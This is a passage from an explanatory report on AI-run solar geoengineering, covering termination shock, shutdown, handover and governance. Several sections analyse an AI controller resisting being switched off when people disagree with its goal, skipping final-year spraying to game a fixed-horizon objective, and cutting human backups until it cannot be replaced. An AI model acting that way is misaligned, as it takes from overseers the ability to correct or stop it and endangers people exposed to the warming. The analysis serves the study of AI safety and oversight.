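| Pandemic that kills a large share of humanity | Perhaps | Doubtful |
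| Global nuclear war | Yes | Very unlikely |

The solar storm is the hardest to judge. Tang and Kemp say that a storm like the Carrington Event, an extreme solar storm in 1859, could damage power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics for months or even years, and would make termination shock highly likely. That may be too pessimistic, because a storm, unlike a nuclear war, would leave governments, pilots and most factories in place, and some airfields could run on generators. But it would affect the spare fleet at the same time as the main one, so having aircraft on several continents would help less than usual.

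Estimates of how often such disasters happen are very uncertain. Tang and Kemp cite a modelled chance of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia of 0.9 per cent a year, or 36 per cent over fifty years. For an extreme solar storm, they cite estimates from 0.46 to 20.3 per cent a decade, or between 2 and 68 per cent over fifty years. Phasing out the cooling slowly, over 80 years, avoids a shock if nothing interrupts it, but a longer phase-out also leaves more time for a disaster to do so.

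### How an AI system could cause a stop

If an AI system directs the programme, the software could also cause the cooling to stop. Tang and Kemp warn that a reinforcement learning system controlling the spraying could draw bad conclusions from incomplete data.

A software fault would be easy to survive if people could still fly the planes. The controller in Kravitz's simulations changed its doses only once a year. If it failed, crews could repeat the previous year's flights, and even with very high emissions the temperature would drift by no more than about 0.06 °C in a year. The danger is greater if the aircraft have no pilots and only the AI can schedule them. A spare fleet that used the same software could fail for the same reason.

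**A cyberattack** is the only kind of attack that Parker and Irvine think could conceivably disable a whole system at once. The attacker need not be a rival state. In 2021 criminals shut down a major American fuel pipeline with ransomware and received about $5 million. In 2000 a disgruntled former contractor attacked the computers of a sewage system in Maroochy, Australia. The operators of an aerosol fleet would at least have months to recover, unlike those of a pipeline.

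**A disputed shutdown** could happen if one government suspected the AI of favouring another's rainfall. It might order the system off while its partners insisted on keeping it, and all the aircraft could stay on the ground until they agreed. Spraying could continue without the AI, but that would be hard if nobody else knew how to run the flights. A six-month halt would do little harm to the climate, but in the box model a two-year halt would bring a quarter of a degree of warming.

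**A changed goal** could stop the cooling even if all the equipment worked. In the simplest case, an operator raises the target from 1.5 to 2 °C. Kravitz's controller corrects errors over about five years, so it would allow roughly half a degree of warming in that time. That is about twice the peak rate of 0.5 °C a decade that Parker and Irvine give for the highest-emission scenario. The controller would still be doing what its operator asked, because the instruction set no limit on the speed of warming.

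A planning system could also stop spraying because its goal covers a fixed period, as the formula J does by ending at year forty. By then, the aerosols-only plan hides about a degree of warming. If a system following that plan skipped the final year of spraying, the temperature would rise by only about 0.05 °C before the period ended, adding 0.003 to J. An average year of spraying improves J by about 0.6, two hundred times as much. A system that also counted money would therefore skip the last year to save its budget, and people would face the rebound after year forty. Replanning every year with a new forty-year horizon would largely fix this, since the final year would never arrive.

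The most dangerous case is an AI agent that has no sponsor and owns the only fleet. Baum and colleagues note that a programme run by a lone actor could end because that actor changed its mind. A software update or further training could have the same effect on an AI, and countries might not have aircraft ready to take over. This case is much less likely than a fault or an attack, because the AI would first have to acquire hundreds of planes. A lone actor would also probably have hidden less warming by then, so the shock would be smaller.

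### Disaster or extinction?

In the box model's main example, a lasting stop would probably be one of the worst disasters in modern history. Temperatures would rise by about a degree in a decade, and SRM360's *What is termination shock?* warns that rapid changes in heat and rainfall could affect food production in many regions. The stop might also trigger larger changes; *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* mentions a collapse of the Atlantic currents and the release of carbon from thawing permafrost. But most of the world's farms, governments and trade would still exist, and people could start spraying again.

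In the worst case, Kravitz's simulation, the aerosols were offsetting nearly 5 °C of warming by 2099. If the cooling had stopped then, the planet would have warmed by about 2.5 °C in ten years by Parker and Irvine's rule, or almost 4 °C in the box model. Nobody has ever farmed through warming that fast. Widespread crop failures over several years could plausibly kill 10 per cent of today's population, more than 800 million people, so a stop on this scale would probably count as a global catastrophe by Tang and Kemp's definition, even without a war or pandemic.

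Extinction would take much more than a sudden stop. The warming would end up at about the level it would have reached without SAI, so the stop mainly makes it happen faster. Some regions would remain cool enough to live in, and survivors would need to feed only themselves. Baum and colleagues' argument that extinction is possible assumes an earlier collapse has already destroyed most of society, and even then they say only that they can't rule it out. That reflects how little anyone knows about such a world and is not an estimate of the chance.

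Termination shock alone is therefore best treated as a possible global catastrophe but a very unlikely cause of extinction. An AI system would change this judgement most if its failure also damaged the systems people need to cope with the warming. For example, if the same software ran the aerosol fleet, the power grid and much of the food supply, one fault could cause both halves of Baum's double catastrophe.

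## Could people switch the AI off and undo what it did?

If an AI system were steering the climate badly, the obvious response would be to switch it off. Whether that would undo its effects depends on whether we mean the particles in the atmosphere, the damage they had done or institutions' reliance on them.

### What would reverse and what would not

The haze would clear by itself within a year or two, but some of the damage would remain. Rain might return to the Sahel within a few years of the end of a northern programme, but a plant species that had grown only there and died out in the drought would still be extinct. An ice sheet that had shrunk would need thousands of years of snowfall to grow back.

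The deep ocean also recovers slowly. In *Flawed Emergency Intervention*, Pflüger, Wieners and colleagues (2024) simulated intense warming with two cooling programmes, one that began early in the century and grew gradually and another that cooled the planet rapidly late in the century. Both cooled the surface, but the late programme failed to release the heat stored in the deep ocean. Soldatenko and Yusupov's optimiser, which had to reach a target temperature in 2100 with as little aerosol as possible, produced a similarly late plan. It would meet the surface target but leave the heat in the deep ocean.

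Solar geoengineering could also be irreversible for political reasons. The aircraft could land tomorrow, but perhaps no government would dare to order it, or none would have the power to.

### How a programme becomes hard to stop

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon develops this worry in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* (2018). She defines a society as locked in to a technology when it keeps using that technology because abandoning it would cost too much, rather than for the technology's own benefits. Her example of a lock-in that has already happened is fossil fuels.

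McKinnon is mainly concerned with how research could lead to deployment. Once funders support one research programme, rival approaches are harder to start. The favoured method then improves with practice, which makes the alternatives look worse. People get used to it, and children who grow up under a paler sky think of it as normal. Countries also have more reason to speed up their own research when others do. Since only deployment can test the method fully, research could gradually turn into deployment.

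Supporters defend this research as a precaution against climate change. McKinnon replies that if research can lock in deployment, and a large deployment risks termination shock, then the research itself calls for precaution. She would accept it only under rules that let someone detect lock-in early and shut the research down quickly and cheaply. Even if everything turned out well, she thinks people in 2300 could fairly complain that we had risked their safety, just as we blame a drunk driver who happens to hit nobody.

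Her argument depends on lock-in being a real prospect, which she accepts is an empirical question. One later event counts against her. Harvard cancelled a prominent field experiment that she had expected within a year or two, so people can evidently still stop research at this stage. Stopping a running programme would be much harder because, unlike ending research, it would warm the planet.

Parker and Irvine find it reassuring that no country could end the cooling alone while others were able to continue it. But they concede that this could lock in a programme that was harming people. Those harmed, a minority or conceivably even a majority, might be unable to end it, especially if they were poor and had little political influence.

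They reply that any side effect worse than termination shock would probably show up during testing or while the programme was still growing. That seems reasonable for ozone loss but doubtful for rainfall, where natural variation could hide a decline for decades.

### How long the cooling would have to last

Supporters often present solar geoengineering as a temporary measure while countries cut emissions and remove carbon dioxide. In *The deployment length of solar radiation modification*, Baur, Nauels and colleagues (2023) estimated how long it might last. They took 355 emission paths that match countries' pledges for 2030 and then diverge, extended them to 2500, and ran each through 600 versions of a simple climate model. In their simulations, geoengineering holds warming at 1.5 °C and ends once warming would stay at that level without it.

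| Path without cooling | Years of cooling needed |
|---|---|
| Warming peaks at about 1.8 °C | 96–195 in half of the runs |
| Warming peaks at about 2.7 °C; 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide removed a year | 99–404, average 221 |
| Warming reaches about 2.4 °C in 2100, in line with current pledges | 159–294 in half of the runs, never under 100 |

Across all the paths, 5 per cent of runs needed no cooling and 15 per cent needed more than 470 years of it, the longest period the study could measure. The table leaves out those longest runs, so it probably understates how long cooling would be needed.

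The periods are so long because getting from 2.4 °C down to 1.5 °C means removing roughly 2 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, at 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes. That would take about 400 years at 5 billion tonnes a year and 133 years at 15 billion. At 40 billion, which is about what the world now emits from fossil fuels each year, it would take 50 years, but building an industry of that size would take decades.

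Neither emission cuts nor carbon removal guarantees that a geoengineering programme would be short, because nobody knows exactly how the climate will respond to them. Baur and colleagues conclude that no one could predict at the start how long it would last. Their most optimistic assumption is that removal on this scale is feasible, which they did not assess.

A programme that began in 2035 and lasted 160 years would end in 2195, and almost everyone living under it would have been born into it. Gardiner and McKinnon (2024) call geoengineering that neglects the interests of later generations "generationally parochial". The AI system would also have gone through many versions by then, each taking over a programme that its users had never known how to run without AI.

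### Why would an AI resist being switched off?

Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whatever the goal is. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even without a fear of death or an instruction to survive.

His remedy is a different kind of goal. As he told CNN, a system could have the job of helping people get the future they want while starting out not knowing what that is. He and his colleagues at Berkeley worked out the consequences in a model called the off-switch game. Let U be the value of a plan to people, which the system doesn't know. The system can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or let people decide. If people judge correctly, letting them decide is at least as good as either of the others:

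E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose a system is considering a larger aerosol dose and puts a 60 per cent chance on it being worth +10 and 40 per cent on −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If people can stop the plan when it's bad, the average rises to 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the system does better by its own goal if it doesn't interfere with the off switch.

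The advantage depends on people judging well. In this example it disappears if they are wrong 40 per cent of the time, because letting them decide is then also worth 2. This is a serious weakness with aerosols, since people might need decades of data to know whether a dose had been good for their region. The advantage also disappears if the system is certain about U, as a system with a fixed temperature target is.

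A controller with a fixed target would not necessarily resist being switched off. The three-term rule doesn't plan ahead and has no information about its own switch, so an engineer can replace it. A planning system that minimised J, the sum of squared temperature errors, could have an incentive to resist, depending on what it expected to happen next. If people were going to take over and keep the same target, J would hardly change and the system would gain almost nothing by resisting. If they planned to run the planet 0.2 °C warmer for twenty years, J would rise by 20 × 0.2² = 0.8. The incentive would therefore be strongest when people wanted to remove the system because they disagreed with its goal. This is a deduction from the formula, and no experiment has tested it with a climate controller.

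### Why people might leave it on

An AI running a cooling programme could stay on without resisting shutdown. Suppose it is offsetting 1 °C of warming, and ministers discover that it has been shifting rain away from several poor countries. If only the AI can run the fleet, switching it off also ends the cooling, so the ministers have to weigh the harm to those countries against a rapid rise in temperature for everyone. They might well leave it running and promise to fix the problem later.

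This argument is an inference from Russell's point and the physics of termination, not a published result. It applies even to a simple program that makes no plans, because the obstacle to switching it off is people's fear of the consequences.

An AI system could also create this dependence without aiming to protect itself. A system that minimised cost would recommend cutting the backup crews because they never flew, the second forecasting team because it nearly always agreed with the first, and the second airfield because one was cheaper to run than two. Each cut would look sensible, and a finance ministry might have proposed it anyway, but after twenty years of such cuts nobody would be able to run the programme without the AI.

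### Removing the AI while the flights continue

The argument fails if the cooling doesn't depend on the AI. Crews could repeat the previous year's flights for a while, but that would be a poor choice if those flights were the problem. The backup should therefore include a simple schedule, agreed beforehand, that releases balanced amounts of aerosol north and south of the equator. It wouldn't be the best programme, but it would keep the temperature steady while people decided what to do.

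Matters get harder as the AI takes on more of the work.

| Job | If people can also do it | If only the AI does it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting doses | Use the agreed schedule | Crews have to guess how much to release, and where |
| Scheduling flights | Return to manual planning, less efficiently | Aircraft stay on the ground |
| Buying and moving sulfur | Use stocks, then existing contracts | Supplies run out within weeks or months |
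| Measuring the climate | Check the AI against independent records | Nobody can tell whether it is misbehaving |
| Forecasting side effects | Compare its advice with another model's | Nobody can judge whether the replacement is better |

Losing independent measurement would probably be the worst of these, because people would lack the evidence for switching the system off. Losing people who understand the forecasts would happen more slowly and be harder to notice. Russell told CNN that people who rely on machines for everything may lose the incentive to learn, and a 150-year commitment would be long enough for that to happen. People would therefore have to maintain their own expertise as well as spare aircraft.

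### How long could a handover take?

Flights might have to stop during a handover, for example if engineers suspected that the AI had altered the aircraft's software. The table applies the one-box climate model from the discussion of termination shock to a programme that hides 1 °C of warming. It assumes that flights resume at the normal rate after the pause.

| Months without flights | Extra warming when flights resume | Highest extra warming afterwards |
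|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 6 | 0.02 °C | 0.05 °C |
| 12 | 0.05 °C | 0.11 °C |
| 24 | 0.15 °C | 0.21 °C |

The planet keeps warming for a year or two after the aircraft resume flying, because the haze takes time to rebuild. So an operator who waited for a clear rise in temperature would restart the flights too late.

More detailed estimates are higher. *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection* (Farley, MacMartin and colleagues, 2024) simulated interruptions of one and two years and used the results to train an emulator. According to SRM360, a one-year interruption lost about 20 per cent of the cooling (0.2 °C in this scenario), and the cooling then recovered quickly. Reflective's *Physical Impacts of Deployment Interruption* uses the same emulator and finds that a programme that has cooled the planet by 0.5 °C over ten years loses about 0.2 °C of that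 cooling two years after it stops.

The table's figures could therefore be two or three times too low. Even so, a six-month gap would cause at most about 0.15 °C of extra warming, not much more than the usual year-to-year variation. Six months seems a reasonable limit, and a careful plan would aim for two or three months.

Here is one possible handover, with the haze calculated on the assumption that the particles last a year on average.

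| Time | What people do | Haze left |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Disconnect the AI from aircraft, depots and data; ground the fleet | 100% |
| Months 1–2 | Inspect aircraft, reinstall software, check temperatures against independent records | Falls to 85% |
| Months 3–6 | Fly half the agreed schedule | Falls to 75% |
| Months 7–18 | Fly the full schedule | Recovers to 91% |
| After that | Adjust the dose once a year with the three-term rule; negotiate a new target | Close to normal |

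In the box model, extra warming under this plan peaks at about 0.04 °C, or around 0.1 °C if the model's estimate is too low by a factor of three.

The plan works only if most of what it needs is ready on the first day. One degree of cooling takes about 660 flights a day. With two pilots per flight and each pilot flying 200 times a year, that requires about 2,400 pilots, half of them ready by the third month. If the aircraft normally flew without pilots, people would have to keep cockpits or remote controls working and let crews practise on some ordinary flights. Storing sulfur is a much smaller problem than providing crews, because a three-month stock would be 1.5 million tonnes, about a week of world production.

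Someone also needs the authority to start, and partners who disagreed about the AI might not grant it. McKinnon scorns this kind of planning in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, her reply to Parker and Irvine, calling their assumptions about global cooperation and lasting trust "heroically optimistic". The physical limit for a handover is about six months, and governments have often taken longer to agree on much smaller matters.

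### Phasing out the cooling

Removing the AI would leave people in charge of a programme they still couldn't stop quickly. At Parker and Irvine's phase-out pace of 50 years for each degree, a programme releasing 12 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year would cut its releases by about 240,000 tonnes and retire about eight of its 400 aircraft each year. The planet would end up a degree warmer than the old target.

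Carbon removal would shorten the phase-out. Removing 15 billion tonnes of CO2 a year would lower the temperature by roughly 0.007 °C annually. If the plan still allowed 0.02 °C of warming a year, the phase-out would take about 37 years and the temperature would end up about 0.75 °C above the target.

Continued emissions would have the opposite effect. If greenhouse gases were still adding 0.025 °C a year, a phase-out at this pace would warm the planet by 0.45 °C a decade, close to the 0.5 °C that Parker and Irvine say most people regard as dangerously fast. To limit total warming to 0.2 °C a decade, the operator would have to keep increasing the dose. A phase-out therefore can't really begin until emissions are near zero.

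The same three-term rule could manage the whole process if people gave it a target that rose by 0.02 °C a year. A planning system that still had the old target would count the rise as an error that grew each year. Over fifty years, these errors would add about 17 to J, more than the 13.8 for doing nothing in the earlier forty-year comparison. People would have to change the planning system's goal, or remove the system, before they started.

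## What rules and design choices stand in the way?

Handovers and phase-outs apply once a programme is running, but laws could stop one from starting, and a better design could leave the AI fewer ways to go wrong.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board says there is no comprehensive international framework for solar geoengineering research or deployment. In *Solar radiation management*, a history of the field's politics since 2006, Jinnah and Dove (2025) object to the common description of the field as ungoverned. Both have a point, because many rules touch on the subject but none was written to settle who may cool the planet.

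### What the law forbids now

The closest thing to a treaty ban is the 1977 Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), negotiated after the United States seeded clouds over South-East Asia to wash out enemy supply routes. Its members promise not to harm one another through hostile use of environmental modification techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". SAI would easily meet that threshold, since the negotiators took "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean months or about a season.

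Hostile intent would be hard to prove. Article III of the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD) protects environmental modification for peaceful purposes, and a government aiming for 1.5 °C could claim a peaceful purpose even if its neighbour's monsoon failed. A state that sprayed to dry out a rival would break the treaty, but the rival would have to prove that intent. Its complaint would go to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. Hostility would be especially hard to show if the operator were an AI system with a temperature target and no goal for rainfall.

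The Convention on Biological Diversity has a more relevant rule. In paragraph 8(w) of decision X/33, adopted in 2010, its members asked governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, except for small-scale research in a controlled setting. The activist Roguski (2026) reprints the paragraph in *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity*. Campaigners call the rule a de facto moratorium. The members reaffirmed it in 2012 and, according to the campaigners at ETC Group (2024), again in a 2024 decision on coral bleaching.

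However, paragraph 8 opens by inviting governments to "consider" its guidance, which is weak language for a ban. The United States, one of the two countries that could cool the planet over everyone else's objections, signed the Convention on Biological Diversity but never ratified it, so it is not a member. In 2012, the convention's members noted that the precautionary approach and customary law were "an incomplete basis for global regulation".

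Customary law binds states even if they have signed no treaty, and the International Court of Justice confirmed in a July 2025 advisory opinion that it includes a duty to prevent significant environmental harm. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use*, by academics campaigning against the technology, also cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has reversed the burden of proof in environmental matters. That reversal could decide a case about aerosols, because a fall in monsoon rain can take decades to detect and whoever bears the burden of proof will probably lose. Usually that is the farmer whose rain failed, but with a reversed burden it would be the operator. However, neither the United States nor China is subject to the Inter-American Court's judgments.

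National and state laws are patchy. Mexico announced a ban on experiments in 2023. Green reports in *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* that Tennessee banned releases in 2024 and Florida made them a felony in 2025, when several states passed bans. These state laws apply only within each state's borders, so they wouldn't cover a fleet that released its gas over the ocean. A US federal rule, which Roguski quotes in *Defend Your Right To Natural Sunshine*, requires people to report releases that change how much sunlight the Earth reflects, but doesn't forbid them.

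Other capable states have taken positions without making them law. The British government said on 29 September 2026 that it doesn't support deployment and has no plans for it, according to the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering's *Governance and Policy*. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union, which includes France and Germany, called for a moratorium on deployment, according to Church's *RECENTI SVILUPPI DELLA GEOINGEGNERIA EVIDENZIANO I PERICOLI DELLA NORMALIZZAZIONE* (2026). *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (2026) reports that India's government think tank has set up a working group on the risks and possible rules.

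### Two failures at the UN

Switzerland has twice tried to get the UN Environment Assembly to take a first step on solar geoengineering. In 2019 it proposed an assessment of the science and possible governance, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked it. In 2024 it led a proposal for an expert group, according to *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*.

That time much of the resistance came from the other direction. African countries, together with Mexico, Colombia, Fiji and Vanuatu, opposed the resolution. Mulugetta, Bhebhe and Hällström defend them in *Solar Geoengineering Is a Dangerous Distraction*, arguing that even entertaining the idea helps the fossil-fuel industry to delay. Legal Planet's *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* (2024) also describes American reluctance to accept international governance. Garard (2024),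 who attended, reports that the governments couldn't agree and the sponsors withdrew the text.

An expert group would not have had the power to stop anybody, but it might have given governments a common account of the evidence, which they would need before judging an AI system's recommendations together.

### The UN paper and the campaign for non-use

On 12 May 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published a working paper on solar radiation modification (SRM), the summary of which was posted to a mailing list (de Richter, 2026, *UNEP*). UNEP concludes that current knowledge "does not support SRM as a viable climate response". It says the methods are deeply uncertain and not ready for use, models rely heavily on idealised assumptions, and some programmes could commit several generations. But it wants a comprehensive assessment and accepts research as a "limited scientific inquiry" under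 globally coordinated oversight.

In SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts*, several researchers objected to the report's headline. Kwesi Quagraine, a Ghanaian climate scientist whose work UNEP cites five times, points out that "the evidence is too weak to justify deployment" and "the evidence shows it isn't viable" are different claims, and that the major assessments support only the first. Joshua Horton adds that if a viable response has to address the cause of warming, adaptation isn't viable either, yet UNEP supports it. Quagraine's distinction seems right, since the open questions are mostly about side effects and who would be in charge.

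The academics behind *Precaution Means Non-Use* think UNEP didn't go far enough. They want an international agreement with five commitments:

- no public funding for developing the technology
- no outdoor experiments
- no patents
- no deployment, even of technology that others have developed
- no support in international bodies for making it a policy option

More than 600 academics from 65 countries had signed an open letter opposing solar geoengineering by January 2026, according to Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Who opposes solar geoengineering*. Africa's environment ministers called for a non-use mechanism in 2023 and again in 2025. Ciel Voilé's *Les ministres africains appellent à un accord de non-utilisation de la géo-ingénierie* (2025) reports that nearly sixty countries of the global South have spoken out against the technology.

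*Why oppose solar geoengineering?* (Bruggink, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight reasons for opposition in policy documents, declarations and academic statements: the risks and uncertainties, the failure to deal with the causes of climate change, the danger of delaying emission cuts, likely breaches of international law, the entrenchment of unjust power, the impossibility of governing it, technological hubris, and violation of the Earth's integrity. Governments tend to stress law, precaution and emission cuts, civil society groups stress colonial history and injustice, and academics stress governability. Bruggink and Gupta also contribute to the campaign, so the paper is a sympathetic account of the opposition, and it doesn't measure how common each view is.

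Better AI would help with only the first of these eight, by predicting some side effects more accurately. It would worsen the worry about hubris, and it would also worsen the worry about unjust power if a few companies in rich countries owned the controller.

A non-use agreement would target the hardest step in the AI scenario by making it illegal to develop or fly the aircraft. It would restrict the software less, because the campaigners say they don't want to ban climate science, and a private laboratory could train a controller in a published climate model without public money or an outdoor experiment. It would also bind only the countries that joined. If the United States and China stayed out, it would stop only countries that those two could have stopped anyway.

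### The case for governed research

Talati argues in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (2025) that research will go ahead even if critics object, and that pushing it out of public view will hand it to private companies and armed forces. She uses two cancelled experiments to show how oversight can fail. Harvard's SCoPEx project would have released a few kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon. Harvard didn't set up an independent advisory committee, which included Talati, until five years after researchers first proposed the project. In 2021 the team planned an equipment-only test in northern Sweden, but called it off after Sámi leaders objected and the committee advised against it.

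The other project sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how the particles spread. The organisers had checked that it was legal, but local officials and residents learned its full scope only after it had begun. The city council stopped it, although independent studies found no harm to health or the environment.

Talati sees Britain's research agency ARIA as a better model. ARIA is funding 22 projects, five of them small outdoor experiments, under an oversight committee that she sits on. ARIA's rules cover only the research it funds. She says no UN agency or other international body is both able and willing to govern the whole field.

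Reflective's roadmap, some of whose costs came up earlier, is the most detailed plan for such research.

| Phase | Time | Cost | Expected cut in uncertainty about cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Existing evidence | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | No estimate |
| 1. Small outdoor experiments | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | About 25% |
| 2. Spread of particles around the globe | 4–11 years | $270 million–1.14 billion | About 66% |
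| 3. Monitored cooling | Ongoing | Not yet known | No estimate |

The first three phases would take 10 to 22 years in sequence and cost $370 million to $1.4 billion. If 66 per cent is the total reduction in uncertainty, the Royal Society's range of 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide per degree would shrink to roughly 11 to 13. That would help with planning the fleet but not with regional rainfall, which is the bigger problem. The roadmap allots three to five years to studying monsoons and tropical winds, mostly through modelling.

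The plan has two decision points where the work could stop. Reflective says the roadmap isn't a governance framework, so somebody else has to decide who may approve going past them. The last phase is a cooling programme, so McKinnon's worry about research turning into deployment applies to it directly. Talati's argument about secrecy is a good reason to do the early phases in public, but a weaker reason for the global tests of phase 2, which other countries could hardly distinguish from the start of a cooling programme.

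### Would any AI law apply?

None of these rules mentions AI. Under its AI Act, the European Union is still phasing in duties such as human oversight for high-risk systems. The Act's high-risk list includes critical infrastructure, but that entry covers only safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, so it leaves out a fleet of aerosol aircraft. Aviation rules might cover the software that flies the planes, but they deal with whether a plane is safe to fly, not what it releases.

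The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and a superpower might well put its fleet in that category. The Act's preamble excludes programs that merely carry out rules written by people. The three-term controller, which is the closest to practical use, does that. It probably isn't AI in the legal sense, but the neural network that Quan and colleagues trained probably is. A foreign operator comes under the Act if it uses the system's output in the EU. No court has decided whether cooling Europe from an airfield in the tropics would count.

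Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including foreseeable harm to public health and safety. This could matter if an adviser, or an agent without a sponsor, ran on such a model. But the duty falls on the developer, not on the government that buys the aircraft. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines catastrophic risk mainly in terms of help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes committed without human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. A controller that follows a government's instructions fits none of these. No regulator has had such a case, so these are interpretations of the legal texts.

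### More objectives and hard limits

Because there is so little law on the subject, much depends on how engineers build the system. They could start by giving it more than one objective. Tracking the difference between north and south, as Kravitz's controller did, would correct a lopsided programme like the northern one in Haywood's simulations. But that controller still produced cold Arctic summers, which shows that each extra objective prevents only the kind of damage that someone anticipated. Objectives can also conflict, as hurricane protection and Sahel rain do, and whoever sets the weights then chooses between two groups of people.

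The system can't trade away a hard limit to meet other goals. Suppose the total dose may never exceed 12 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, and neither the total nor the dose at any site may change by more than half a million tonnes from one year to the next. Reaching the full dose would then take at least 24 years, which rules out the large initial dose that Quan's network chose when it started late.

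Suppose the programme has reached 12 million tonnes, split evenly between one northern and one southern site. The system's goal includes only global temperature and cost, and the northern airfield is cheaper, so every year the system moves 0.3 million tonnes from the southern site to the northern one.

| Year | North (million tonnes) | South (million tonnes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
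| 5 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 9.0 |

No step breaks a limit, and the global temperature hardly moves. By year nine the north is getting 5.4 million tonnes more than the south, which is more than the northern dose that dried out the Sahel in Haywood's model. The comparison is rough because the southern haze would offset some of the effects, but the direction of the effect is clear. Capping the difference at 1 million tonnes would stop the drift in its second year. The system could then drift in some other way, such as by moving flights to a cheaper season, unless that had a limit too.

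Limits on changes to the dose can also do harm. If a volcano the size of Pinatubo erupted, the operator would want to cut the dose at once. If the limit allowed a change of only half a million tonnes, the stratosphere would receive about 26 million tonnes that year instead of 12. Engineers could exempt reductions, but then the limit would no longer prevent a sudden stop. A better rule might let people approve an emergency cut but forbid the system to make one by itself.

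### A system that asks

The kind of system Russell proposes starts out unsure what people want, so it has a reason to ask before taking a large or unusual step. It might have noticed that the northern airfields were cheap and asked whether people objected to using them.

The outcome depends on what the system is unsure about. A designer could make the system uncertain whether the target should be 1.4 or 1.5 °C but certain that only temperature matters. It would then ask careful questions about the target but none about rainfall.

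The outcome also depends on whom the system asks. Suppose a larger dose is worth +10 to the ministers who own the system and −30 to farmers in another country. If the system consults only the ministers, it learns that they want the plan and goes ahead, for a net loss of 20. In *Human Compatible*, Russell treats conflicts between people's preferences as one of the main complications of his idea. Asking everyone wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the farmers may not know any better than the ministers how the dose would affect their rain.

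### Approval and advice

Requiring people to approve each yearly plan would let them catch sudden changes and give them a regular chance to stop. It would do less against the drift in the example, because each plan moves 2.5 per cent of the dose and an official who compares it with last year's will find little to object to. Officials should also compare every plan with the original.

The people who decide on the AI's plan also need a way to reject it without grounding the fleet, so the rules should make the agreed balanced schedule the default. Since the AI writes the plan, it can steer their decision by what it leaves out. Asking for several plans, at least one from a different model, would make that harder.

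Limiting AI to advice is the strictest of these choices. A system with no access to the aircraft can't change a dose or ground the fleet through a software fault. But people may still follow bad advice, and the limit wouldn't stop a government from using sound advice to plan a programme that harms its neighbours. Every safeguard in this section that relies on the operator's goodwill would also fail against such a government.

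### Approval by one government

Suppose the United States flies the fleet and its president approves every plan. An elected government can accept some risks on behalf of its citizens, who can vote it out, but it has no authority to accept them for farmers in Niger. Only about 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States. The president wouldn't be neutral, because American coasts and the Sahel have opposite interests in a northern programme. Even if all ten states that could build a fleet agreed, they would represent a little under half of humanity.

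The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples sets the stricter standard of free, prior and informed consent. Academics calling for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement argue that consultation falls short of this standard if it doesn't bind the decision-maker. A country that attends a conference on aerosols and loses the argument has not consented to the outcome. The Sámi objection to the Harvard test led the researchers to cancel it.

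But if the standard applied to the whole planet, every community would have a veto. One refusal could block cooling that might save lives in hot, poor countries, where most people never consented to the warming either. Weitzman's three-quarters vote is a compromise, but it would still overrule up to a quarter of the world.

"Informed" may be the hardest part to satisfy while models disagree about regional rainfall. Portia Adade Williams, a Ghanaian researcher, told SRM360 that without research and open dialogue, vulnerable regions such as Africa could face decisions without adequate knowledge or representation. Africa's environment ministers have drawn a different conclusion from the same vulnerability and oppose deployment. That is the official position for now, so a programme that began today would go against the stated wishes of governments across the continent, including those of the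 Sahel.
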